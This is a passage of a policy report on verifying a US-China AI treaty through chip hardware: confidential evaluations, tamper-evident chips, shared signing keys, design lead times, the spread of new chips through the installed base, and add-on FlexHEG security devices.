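With confidential computing, a state can have its model tested without handing it over. One state supplies the encrypted model and the other supplies the encrypted test questions. Only a program that both have read in advance can use them, and the chip signs the result. If the program releases only "pass" or "fail", few secrets can leak. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations of this general kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group. The participants were cooperating,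 so the pilot is little evidence of how the method would hold up against a state that wants to break the chip.

The method also requires both states to trust the chip, which is harder to achieve than in export control. When China checks a GPU in Virginia, the designer and the owner are both American, and Nvidia could have designed the chip to report false information.

### China's response to a one-sided mechanism

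An inspected state may reject a mechanism it did not help design. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown in the H20 chip. Fortune (2025) reported that officials demanded that Nvidia explain the "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

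The regulator's statement linked its concern to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) pointed to the Chip Security Act, Senator Tom Cotton's location-verification bill. Congress had not passed the bill, so chips were not yet required to have the feature, but the proposal alone was enough to cast suspicion on a chip made for the Chinese market. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reported that the story spread all over Chinese social media the same day.

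Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors that would allow remote access or control. Soon afterwards, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that nobody should add them, because a hardwired control is a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia preferred optional software that customers install knowingly. The overseas cloud companies that must now use Fleet Intelligence, as Martin reported, will know about the software but have little choice if they want to keep buying GPUs.

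The denial could not settle the matter because the regulator had no way to check it. An attestation would not have helped either, since it relies on Nvidia's approval of the firmware, which the regulator doubted.

This is only one episode, and the regulator may have had other motives, such as leverage in trade talks or steering buyers towards Chinese chips. It was also reacting to a mechanism that would have served only the United States. China might respond differently to a reciprocal mechanism whose design it could inspect.

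### Hardware requirements

The table sorts the requirements by what could meet them. The entries are judgements based on mechanisms researchers have proposed, few of which anyone has built for a treaty.

| Requirement | Software on current chips | New firmware on current chips | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of location | Timed checks, if the chip's key is safe | Faster replies | A dedicated reply circuit |
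| Evidence of workloads | Logs that the owner could falsify | Signed records of each job | Protected counters that expose missing records |
| Tests that reveal only the result | Possible with confidential computing, if both sides trust the chip | Repairs to some flaws | Stronger protection against physical attack |
| A design open to inspection | Open driver code | Published firmware code | An open root of trust |
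| Proof that finished chips match the design | No | No | A small, separate security block that is easier to examine |
| Keys that no single government controls | No | A second party's own certificate, but no control over updates | A rule that firmware needs two signatures |
| Resistance to a state laboratory | No | No | Tamper sensors and keys that disappear during an attack |

Two of the requirements could be partly met without changing the chip. Nvidia could share the circuit layout of its current chips so that a laboratory could check finished chips against it, and seals and cameras around a server could reveal some physical attacks.

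#### Matching a chip to its design

Baker and colleagues describe how a state could check chips from a factory it doesn't trust. The state's laboratory takes a chip apart, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and compares the images with the designer's disclosed layout. It then has to confirm that this layout matches the readable description of the circuits, because a chip that faithfully copied a misleading layout would pass the first comparison.

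Modern chips have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as the security block, or scanning each layer with a different microscope, using a separate chip for each layer. Scanning destroys the chips, so inspectors would have to rely on a random sample.

The sample can be fairly small if only large violations matter. Suppose a state would need to alter 5,000 of its 100,000 AI chips to break the treaty. As with the inspections described earlier, a random sample of 60 would very probably include at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the sample would cost $1.8 million, plus the laboratory work. The cost would rise if faster scanning required several copies of each chip.

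Sampling cannot find a back door that the designer put in the agreed design. Someone has to read the design or prove mathematically that it does what it should, which is practical only for a small block of circuits. The designer also has to reveal valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues think this disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. Nvidia may disagree, and a published design also helps a state looking for flaws to exploit. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might publish some details of a verification system and keep others secret.

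#### Sharing control of the keys

Whoever signs a chip's firmware can change what the chip reports. If states do not trust the chip's designer, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's signing key and letting the verifying state approve firmware. This would stop the designer from cheating, but the inspected state would have to run code approved by its rival. Requiring signatures from both states would be fairer, but it would need new first-stage code in the chip.

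The states would also have to replace Nvidia's list of approved firmware measurements with one that neither can falsify. Baker and colleagues propose that the two states emulate a correct start-up together, on equipment that protects both sides' secrets, and record the resulting measurements.

Control of the keys matters even more if chips need regular permission to run. A state that issued licences for its rival's chips could detect hidden data centres, which would stop working, but in a crisis it could also shut down the chips its rival's economy depends on. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licences from a small number of chips. The verifying state knows which chips these are and monitors all communication with them, so it can see which other chips receive permission but cannot withhold it.

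A more ambitious proposal would require several governments to sign before a large training run could start. Ansari notes that no prototype exists and that the designers would have to decide what happens when one government doesn't respond.

#### Making an attack visible

A state laboratory can cut into a chip and rewire its circuits with a focused beam of ions. Ansari considers it implausible that even a very capable state would do this to thousands of chips one by one. A back door added during design, manufacture or packaging is more dangerous because it affects a whole production run.

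Ansari therefore argues that a treaty needs tamper-evident hardware more than tamper-proof hardware. An attack may succeed, but it has to leave traces that an inspector would later find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This standard is easier for chip designers to meet but demands more of the inspected state, which must let inspectors examine chips they choose at random.

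#### Recording what the chips did

Baker and colleagues propose that chips produce a signed certificate for each job. The operator declares whether the job is training or ordinary use, and which parts of memory hold the model and the data. Trusted firmware and operating software check this declaration against what the chips do and sign the result. A later test can confirm, for example, that the model in the certificate is the one that passed its safety evaluation.

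An operator could disguise a forbidden model as harmless data, and nobody has a complete method for detecting this. The operator could also add uncontrolled chips to a cluster of controlled ones. To prevent this, each chip could check that its neighbours have valid certificates before working with them.

The operator must not be able to hide a certificate either. A protected counter could record how many certificates the chip has issued. Alternatively, the verifying state could compare the certificates with the total work the chips could have done. If a data centre runs 10,000 GPUs for 30 days, its operator must account for 7.2 million GPU-hours. If the certificates cover only 5 million, the operator has to explain the other 2.2 million, perhaps with maintenance records. This second method requires less from the chip, but the verifying state must know how many chips there are and how fast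 they run.

Developers have already released a limited version of these certificates as open-source software. Updated firmware could probably add similar certificates to chips with a suitable root of trust, but any flaw in those chips' circuits would also affect the certificates.

### Obstacles in current chips

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. They drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts, whom they asked to point out errors and omissions or answer narrower technical questions.

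The industry's security record is mixed. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features made by leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. But publicly known methods of bypassing the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date.

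Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies develop chips. Academics they interviewed said hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Six interviewees favoured a part of the chip used only for security, which Baker and colleagues said Nvidia's GPUs lacked. The claim about Nvidia seems too strong for Hopper and Blackwell, since the Linux kernel documentation describes a dedicated security processor in both.

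Money and outside testing could improve matters on both counts. The other four obstacles come with the use of fast commercial chips to police their own owners:

- Security can make a chip slower or delay its release, so designers have a commercial reason to do less of it.
- The verifying state may not trust the designer or the factory.
- The inspected state may control the building and the network around the chip.
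- Nobody can repair most flaws in the circuits after manufacture.

If a flaw forced a state to replace 4 million H100s, the replacements would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre GPUs of all types in 2023.

Some of these findings come from only one or two anonymous experts, but later events support the overall picture. For example, Chuang and colleagues cheaply extracted keys from Intel processors, the kind of failure one would expect from the list. Baker and colleagues still allow that existing chips may prove secure enough, but states would want much better evidence of this before relying on them alone.

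### Readiness of the mechanisms

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale in April 2026. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or a production system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a prototype. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a treaty.

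| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Location checks | Near-term in software, requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial hardware, requires R&D against a state |
| Confidential proof of workloads | Requires R&D |
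| Proof of training, by re-running parts of it | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several governments' approval | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of literature published from 2022 to 2026, not a panel's judgment or test results. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Secret work by governments or chip companies could be further ahead.

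Some ratings already look too low. The signed location exchange that researchers demonstrated on H100s seems to meet the definition of "currently deployable". Ansari marked down confidential proof of workloads partly because protection did not extend across several GPUs, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation now protects a rack of 72 GPUs. A frontier training run still uses thousands. Neither advance provides a meter or a root of trust that two rival governments could accept.

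Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of metering and proof of training, but Ansari's list of core treaty mechanisms also includes physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, which states can already use to a large extent.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately and would work with chips of any age or designer. Inspectors would also have to monitor factories and the supply chain to keep new chips from going to secret sites.

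Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by counting them, but Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to restrict the computation from outside. Inspectors could confirm that a group of, say, 128 chips has fast internal connections and only a very slow link to anything else. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed for a big training run with chips outside the group. The inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the operator's code.

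Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and only one depends on security features inside AI chips. Two others use separate devices to monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The human layers rely on the size of AI projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254, so a state that broke an agreement might have to keep hundreds of people quiet. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a factory would normally know about a change to an existing design, which makes a secret back door riskier too. But a state could use a small, carefully vetted team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

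Ansari cites a study in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and processor data, but nobody has systematically tested such methods on operators who disguise their work. Inspectors can't distinguish training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Recording all the traffic on a fast network connection could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to sample the traffic or analyse it as it passes. Re-running part of a rival's training requires a data centre that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

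The case for outside evidence is therefore strongest when an agreement limits the number or location of chips. Inspectors can check those limits without waiting for new silicon, and the inspected state can see what they are doing. If an agreement covers particular models or training runs, inspectors relying on outside evidence have to infer what happened inside the chip. Secure on-chip records would reduce the margin of error and could reduce the number of visits, although inspectors would still have to look for tampering. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the approaches they survey, inside and outside the chip, to need years of research.

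### Chinese-designed accelerators

If only American-designed chips had treaty features, China could do its declared work on Nvidia GPUs and its secret work on Huawei's chips. The United States can set conditions for the chips its companies export, but only the Chinese government can require features in chips designed and sold in China. The two states would have to agree on what every AI chip must be able to prove, whoever designed it.

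Estimates of how quickly China is catching up vary. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also describes a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip development. If that happened in China, features built into American chips would cover a shrinking share of the country's computing power.

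Huawei may already have some of the necessary technology. Baker and colleagues list the company with Nvidia, Google and Graphcore among the designers that have built or announced forms of confidential computing. But this feature is meant to protect cloud customers, and it is no more secure against attack by a state in Huawei's chips than in Nvidia's.

A Huawei chip in Guizhou would give China less reason to fear a hidden American function, but the United States more reason to doubt the chip's reports. Its designer and owner would both be under Chinese jurisdiction, and its factory might be too. The chip could have a second identity key, or a mode in which it ran without recording anything.

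Huawei could also understate the chip's speed. If it published half the true figure, a data centre could use half its capacity for secret work and still appear to account for all of it. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip's performance with that of known ones, or scanning its circuits to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle. China would need the same checks on Nvidia chips in Virginia.

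Both countries could build the same open root of trust into their chips, so their experts would have only one security design to study. The experts would still have to examine how it connected to each company's processor and sample chips from each factory. A flaw in the shared design would cast doubt on the evidence from both countries.

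## When treaty-ready hardware has to be specified

After an agreement on what AI chips must be able to prove, designers need years to turn the requirements into a product, and factories then need years to make enough new chips to outnumber the old ones. States that want most chips to meet the requirements by a target date have to agree on them early enough to allow for both delays.

### From requirements to working servers

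Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, an introduction to chip-design software from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, divide the development of a chip into thirteen stages. The stages overlap in practice, and a problem that turns up late can send engineers back several steps. In shortened form, the work goes like this:

1. Planners set the requirements, such as performance, power use, cost and launch date, and choose which ready-made circuit blocks to include.
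2. Architects divide the chip into blocks and give each one a share of the area and the connections.
3. Engineers describe the circuits in code.
4. Verification engineers test whether the circuits in the code do what they should.
5. The team freezes the code. From then on it allows only bug fixes, and each fix needs a formal review and new checks.
6. Engineers turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires and check that the factory can make it.
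7. At tape-out, the designer sends the layout to the factory, which makes the masks, the stencils for printing the circuits.
8. The first chips come back, typically 8 to 12 weeks later, and engineers test them.
9. The designer corrects the layout and orders new chips, often more than once.
10. The factory starts volume production. Other companies build the chips into servers and racks, and data centres install them.

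Verifying the chip design can take up to 70% of the effort. Engineers run tens of thousands of test cases through a simulation of the chip, and the last tenth of the cases can take weeks more work. For small blocks, they can also prove mathematically that a rule holds for every possible input. Proofs suit security rules because an attacker will look for any case the tests missed.

The first version of a chip rarely goes on sale, and correcting it adds months whether the change is minor or major. A minor correction changes some of the metal wiring and needs only a few new masks. A major one requires repeating the design, verification and layout work and usually needs a complete new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip.

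Wong and colleagues give no durations for the stages before tape-out. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the development of an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, and often longer. That figure seems to end at tape-out, since the last task it covers is preparing for manufacture. The first chips then take two or three months, one corrected version takes another two or three, and the first production wafers take three or four months in the factory. The total is 25 to 34 months, excluding time for testing the chips, correcting the design or building servers. Three years is therefore a reasonable design lead time for a chip with demanding new features, though two years is possible if little goes wrong.

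### The dates of one accelerator

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI chip, from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI called this possibly the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced chip of its kind.

The nine months cover only part of the project. By October 2025 the two companies had spent 18 months designing chips together, according to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*. The announcement gives no date for tape-out, but the factory's usual turnaround roughly limits when it could have happened.

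| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About April 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom start working together on chip designs |
| August 2025 at the latest (inferred) | The nine-month design period begins |
| May 2026 at the latest (inferred) | Tape-out |
| 24 June 2026 | OpenAI announces that sample chips are running AI models in the laboratory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2029 | Planned completion of 10 gigawatts of capacity |

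The design lead time was therefore between 16 and 32 months, depending on when the companies settled the requirements. This was a favourable case. Jalapeño is for running models, not training them, as Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) notes. OpenAI was designing for its own use, with a partner that had made many such chips before, and neither company had to convince a rival government that the chip could be trusted.

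An older project also beat the usual schedule. Synopsys' *Neuchips achieves rapid AI accelerator chip development in 18 months* says that the Taiwanese company Neuchips taped out a large AI chip in 18 months, and that such chips often need three to four years. Synopsys sold Neuchips the design tools, so it has an interest in making the usual schedule sound long. But it plausibly attributes the speed to Neuchips' use of ready-made circuit blocks and to testing the design on hardware that imitates a chip. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* says this hardware cut a full simulation from two weeks to about 20 minutes.

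### Several generations at once

In 2024 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia was "on a one-year rhythm", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap*. That doesn't mean Nvidia designs a GPU in a year, because a company that needs three years for each design can still release one every year by starting a new one each year and working on three at once.

Nvidia's plans in the summer of 2026 show the overlap. The company was preparing Rubin and, according to Epoch AI, had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. Work on the follow-up, Rubin Ultra, was far enough along that Nvidia had reportedly dropped its original layout over manufacturing concerns, according to *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026). *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Intel was close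 to a deal to help make and package the later Feynman GPUs.

Designers start talking to suppliers about capacity at the planning stage, so the Feynman report doesn't show how complete the circuits were. But if a government published new requirements in December 2026, they would almost certainly come too late for Rubin Ultra, and might come too late for Feynman if the required features affected the whole chip.

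The manufacturing process can add to the lead time. Nvidia and other leading customers help factories develop new processes and get access to them more than three years before production, according to Wong and colleagues. Customers of Intel's 18A process had an early version of its design rules in September 2022 and the final version in July 2024, but Intel did not launch its own first processors on 18A until January 2026.

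One advantage of yearly chip generations is that a feature that misses one can go into the next. Chip companies have a strong reason to let a late feature wait rather than hold up the chip, since Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars.

### The last chance to add each feature

How late a designer can add a security feature depends on how much of the chip it affects. The table shows the latest design stage for adding each feature that a treaty might need, assuming the designer wants to avoid a major correction. Such a correction could add almost anything but would mean repeating most of the work.

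| Feature | Last practical point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metering blocks spread across the chip | Architecture | Every part of the processor has to leave room for them |
| Reply circuit with its own network connection | Architecture | It needs space on the chip, outside connections and a place on the circuit board |
| Tamper sensors and a protective enclosure | Architecture | They affect power, cooling and packaging |
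| Protected usage counters | Code freeze | They are new functions, so engineers have to verify them with the rest of the chip |
| Rule that firmware needs two signatures | Code freeze | The first-stage code and the circuits that enforce it must work together |
| Small repair to a security circuit | Testing of the first chips | A change to the metal wiring may be enough |
| A second state's public key | Final factory tests | The factory can set fuses at this point, if the design has reserved some |
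| Signed location replies or job certificates | After sale | Firmware can use the existing root of trust |

The last row applies only to features that the existing circuits can support. If the root of trust has a flaw or lacks a function that a feature needs, that feature belongs in a higher row.

Designers often scatter spare logic gates across a chip so that they can make late repairs by changing only the wiring. They could fix a broken counter with a few spare gates, but they could not build a tamper sensor from them.

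States could similarly reserve room on chips for features before they agree on how to use them. For example, a chip could include an unused slot for a second public key, along with the circuits to check it. This would take little space, and states that later reached an agreement would not have to wait for another generation of chips. However, buyers might reasonably want to know whose key would go in the slot.

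#### Preparing the security block in advance

The company designing a typical large chip writes only about 20% to 30% of its circuit code from scratch. The rest is reused from older designs or licensed from other companies. Planners choose blocks that will be ready in time, so a finished and tested security block is much more likely to be included than one that exists only as a list of requirements.

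This favours an open root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, because engineers from both countries could develop and examine a treaty version before any company had committed to using it in a chip. This approach would not work for metering blocks, which have to be closely fitted to each company's processor.

#### Fitting in a rival's review

A rival state also needs time to examine the design. If its experts first see the code after the freeze, they may find a problem that the designer can fix only by reopening the design. They would do better to review the code while the designer is still verifying it, and then compare the first chips with the layout while the designer's engineers are testing them. This saves time, but it lets the rival see an unreleased product.

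### Comparing the estimates

Published estimates for new hardware range from nine months to four years, partly because they measure different things.

In the estimate most relevant to a treaty, Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that AI chips with better security would probably take at least two years, including time to test them thoroughly and satisfy both sides that nobody had added a back door. The two years would run from the start of a serious project. For on-chip metering, which still lacked a prototype in April 2026, that period had probably not begun.

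Transformer reports that critics of the Chip Security Act argued companies could not meet the bill's 180-day deadline, because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie, then a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that current Nvidia processors already contain the key that a location check needs. IAPS has estimated that companies could introduce such a check in as little as six months. Both estimates can be right, because the critics were describing new circuits and IAPS was describing a firmware update.

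| Estimate | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, as cited by Transformer | As little as six months | A location check on existing chips |
| OpenAI | Nine months | Initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño |
| TechTime | 18 to 24 months, often longer | Development of an advanced chip, apparently to tape-out |
| Scher and Thiergart | At least two years | AI chips with better security |
| Critics cited by Transformer | Two to three years | Major architectural changes |
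| Synopsys | Three to four years | A large AI chip, to tape-out |

Two to three years is a fair range for an experienced company that already knows what it has to build. The longer end is safer for planning. The states would need to finish negotiating the requirements before this period began, and none of the estimates includes time for those talks.

### What AI tools shorten

Nvidia uses AI at many stages of chip design. One of the clearest gains is in adapting the standard cell library, a catalogue of basic circuit elements, to each new manufacturing process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and one GPU can now do it overnight. This probably speeds up the chip's launch by much less than ten months, because other engineers can work on its architecture and code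 at the same time.

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in the same article that design verification was the "really long pole", and that the company still had to test designs on special hardware. AI tools are now moving into this stage. In July 2026 Synopsys announced an agent that manages the whole verification cycle, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. Synopsys's agents have also begun to handle heat and physical layout. Many of the faults that force a new production run begin there, according to Futurum Group's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex*. Nvidia reported a smaller gain from hardware, with two leading verification programs running 1.5 times as fast on its Vera processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

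Jalapeño is better evidence of a shorter schedule because it is a finished design. OpenAI says its models sped up parts of the work, but it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between the two engineering teams. The announcement does not separate these effects, so some of the speed might have been possible without AI.

Companies may also use better tools to build more complicated chips instead of finishing sooner. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows about 50% a year and designers' productivity about 20%. At those rates, the work needed to design a leading chip grows by about a quarter each year, and AI has to offset that growth before it can bring launch dates forward.

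Dally said that some of Nvidia's AI tools produce "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with", which are 20% to 30% better than human designs. Such designs are welcome in most of a GPU, but under a treaty a rival's experts have to understand the security block, so a slightly larger circuit with a clear design would be more useful there.

#### The stages that remain

Chen predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that many advanced chip projects will shrink to between six and nine months, and that manufacturing will then become a more visible constraint. Jalapeño suggests that the shorter timeline is realistic. The prediction about manufacturing follows because wafers pass through thousands of physical steps that better design software doesn't speed up. Designers can pay for priority, which saves several weeks on the first chips, but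 a factory can't give every customer priority.

If design took nine months instead of 18 to 24, the earlier calculation would give 16 to 19 months, plus time for testing and assembly. Even if design were instant, manufacturing would still take seven to ten months. AI could reduce factory time indirectly by catching serious mistakes before tape-out, which would avoid an extra production run.

Reliability tests also take time. Factories typically run chips hot for 72 to 168 hours to find the ones that would fail early, but some uses call for up to 1,000 hours. A tamper sensor that has to work for years without mistakenly destroying honest customers' chips might well need the longer test.

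Problems can also appear after the chip works. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis report that trouble with a large circuit board had held up the rack. Soon afterwards, Nvidia said that its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address the rumoured delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). A similar problem could delay a treaty feature that depends on the rack, such as proof that a switch and its GPUs are in the same place, even if every chip arrived on time.

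### How quickly new chips replace the old

The first chips with a new feature join a large installed base that lacks it, but the base is growing so quickly that the new chips soon make up most of it. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power when the feature arrives, and the total grows 2.5-fold each year. A year later there are 250 units, of which 150 are new, so 60% have the feature. The share is 84% after two years and 94% after three.

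In general, if the total grows by a factor G each year, every new chip has the feature and no old chip retires, then after t years:

**share with the feature = 1 − G^(−t)**

If total computing power grows by a factor of G each year, old chips make up G^(−t) of the total after t years. New chips reach 90% of the total when it has grown tenfold, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln G years. That is 3.3 years if computing power doubles annually and 2.1 years if it triples.

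Recent growth lies between these rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base will eventually grow at the same rate. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world total roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected growth of two- to threefold a year to continue.

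The next table works backwards from a goal of having the feature in 90% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2032.

| Annual growth | Time to reach 90% | First volume shipments | Requirements due, three-year lead time | Requirements due, two-year lead time | Requirements due, 18-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | September 2029 | September 2026 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
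| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | June 2030 | June 2027 | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | November 2030 | November 2027 | November 2028 | May 2029 |

At the current growth rate and with a three-year lead time, states would have to settle the requirements by about June 2027. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, they would already have missed the deadline. With an 18-month lead time, which AI tools might make possible, they would have until late 2028, but only if a rival's review added no time.

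#### Growth may slow

The deadline is sensitive to growth over the next six years, which nobody can predict well. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. It also notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that rapid growth after 2026 is not guaranteed.

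Slower growth would keep the old chips important for longer. In the extreme case, sales that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would stop growing on the day the feature arrived. If no chips were retired, the new ones would then take almost ten years to reach 90% of the total.

A treaty could itself cause such a slowdown. If the United States and China agreed to limit the production of AI chips, they would also delay the spread of the features they needed to verify other parts of the agreement. They could make up for this by retiring old chips on a schedule, and inspectors would have to monitor the retirements.

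#### Old chips retire, but may not disappear

The formula assumes that old chips never retire, so it slightly overestimates the time needed to reach the 90% mark. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia AI chips typically last three to six years. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, a six-year lifespan would make the 90% mark arrive only about two weeks earlier, because few of the chips in use at any time are old. A three-year lifespan would make it arrive about six months earlier.

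Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips in its database, and explains in *AI Chip Sales* that they probably have little effect on the total. Ignoring retirement may be safer for a treaty, because a company can retire a GPU that uses too much electricity to be profitable, then sell it to someone who cares less about the cost.

#### Not every new chip will have the feature

The assumption that all new chips carry the feature is more optimistic. If 95% of new computing power has it, reaching 90% of total computing power takes 3.2 years instead of 2.5, so the requirements are due about eight months earlier. If only 90% of new computing power has it, the share of the total with the feature never quite reaches 90% unless old chips retire.

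Requirements that covered only Nvidia would miss a large and growing part of the market, including Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI also tracks sales by Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and OpenAI plans to add its own chip, Jalapeño. These companies release chips on different schedules, so the feature would arrive in stages, and the slowest large company would determine the date from which the formula applies.

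The world could also reach the 90% goal without a single chip in China having the feature. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. For an agreement between the two countries, each would want a separate calculation for the other, based on the other's growth rate and chip designers.

#### Delivery is not installation

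Sales figures include chips that may not yet be installed in a data centre. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The delay can shrink: the cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and a few weeks by the end of that year. A one-quarter delay would move the deadline from June 2027 to March 2027.

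### The chips that remain

Even if 90% of computing power has the feature, the other 10% could be very large. In the slowest case in the table, with growth of only 2-fold a year, there would be about 250 million H100-equivalents of older computing power by September 2029, more than 12 times the world's total at the end of 2025. Faster growth would bring the 90% mark sooner but leave even more older computing power, because factories would make more chips before the feature arrived.

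The old chips would also make up more than 10% of the chips inspectors have to count, because newer chips are more powerful and the number of chips grows more slowly than total computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

A small share of the world's AI computing power matters if one organisation can gather the chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled to China accounted for about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, roughly as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

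A state that wanted to train a model in secret would have good reason to use its older chips, because they would keep no protected record of the work. Inspectors would have to find those chips and watch them until they wore out, unless the states agreed to destroy them or fit them with separate security devices.

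## Devices added beside existing chips

Some researchers propose building a small security device separately and attaching it to an AI chip or its server, as an intermediate option between a firmware update and a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a device can be much slower than the AI chip. Engineers can therefore keep it simple, and factories can produce it quickly in large numbers.

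The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, based on an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline, described a "compliance processor" that would inspect instructions before the AI chip could run them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for the British research agency ARIA. The two main parts of its design are a tamper-resistant enclosure around the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" inside the enclosure that checks what the chip does. "Flexible" means states can change the rules after installation.

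### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if states only want a reliable record of past use. For assurance about future use, the enclosure also has to disable the AI chip when someone breaks in. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about being caught could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

Some ways of disabling a chip have to be part of its original design. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest a method that does not, in which large capacitors send a destructive voltage into the chip when sensors detect an intrusion. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

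Air or liquid has to carry away the chip's heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200, without leaving a hole in the enclosure for an attacker's tools. Air could pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

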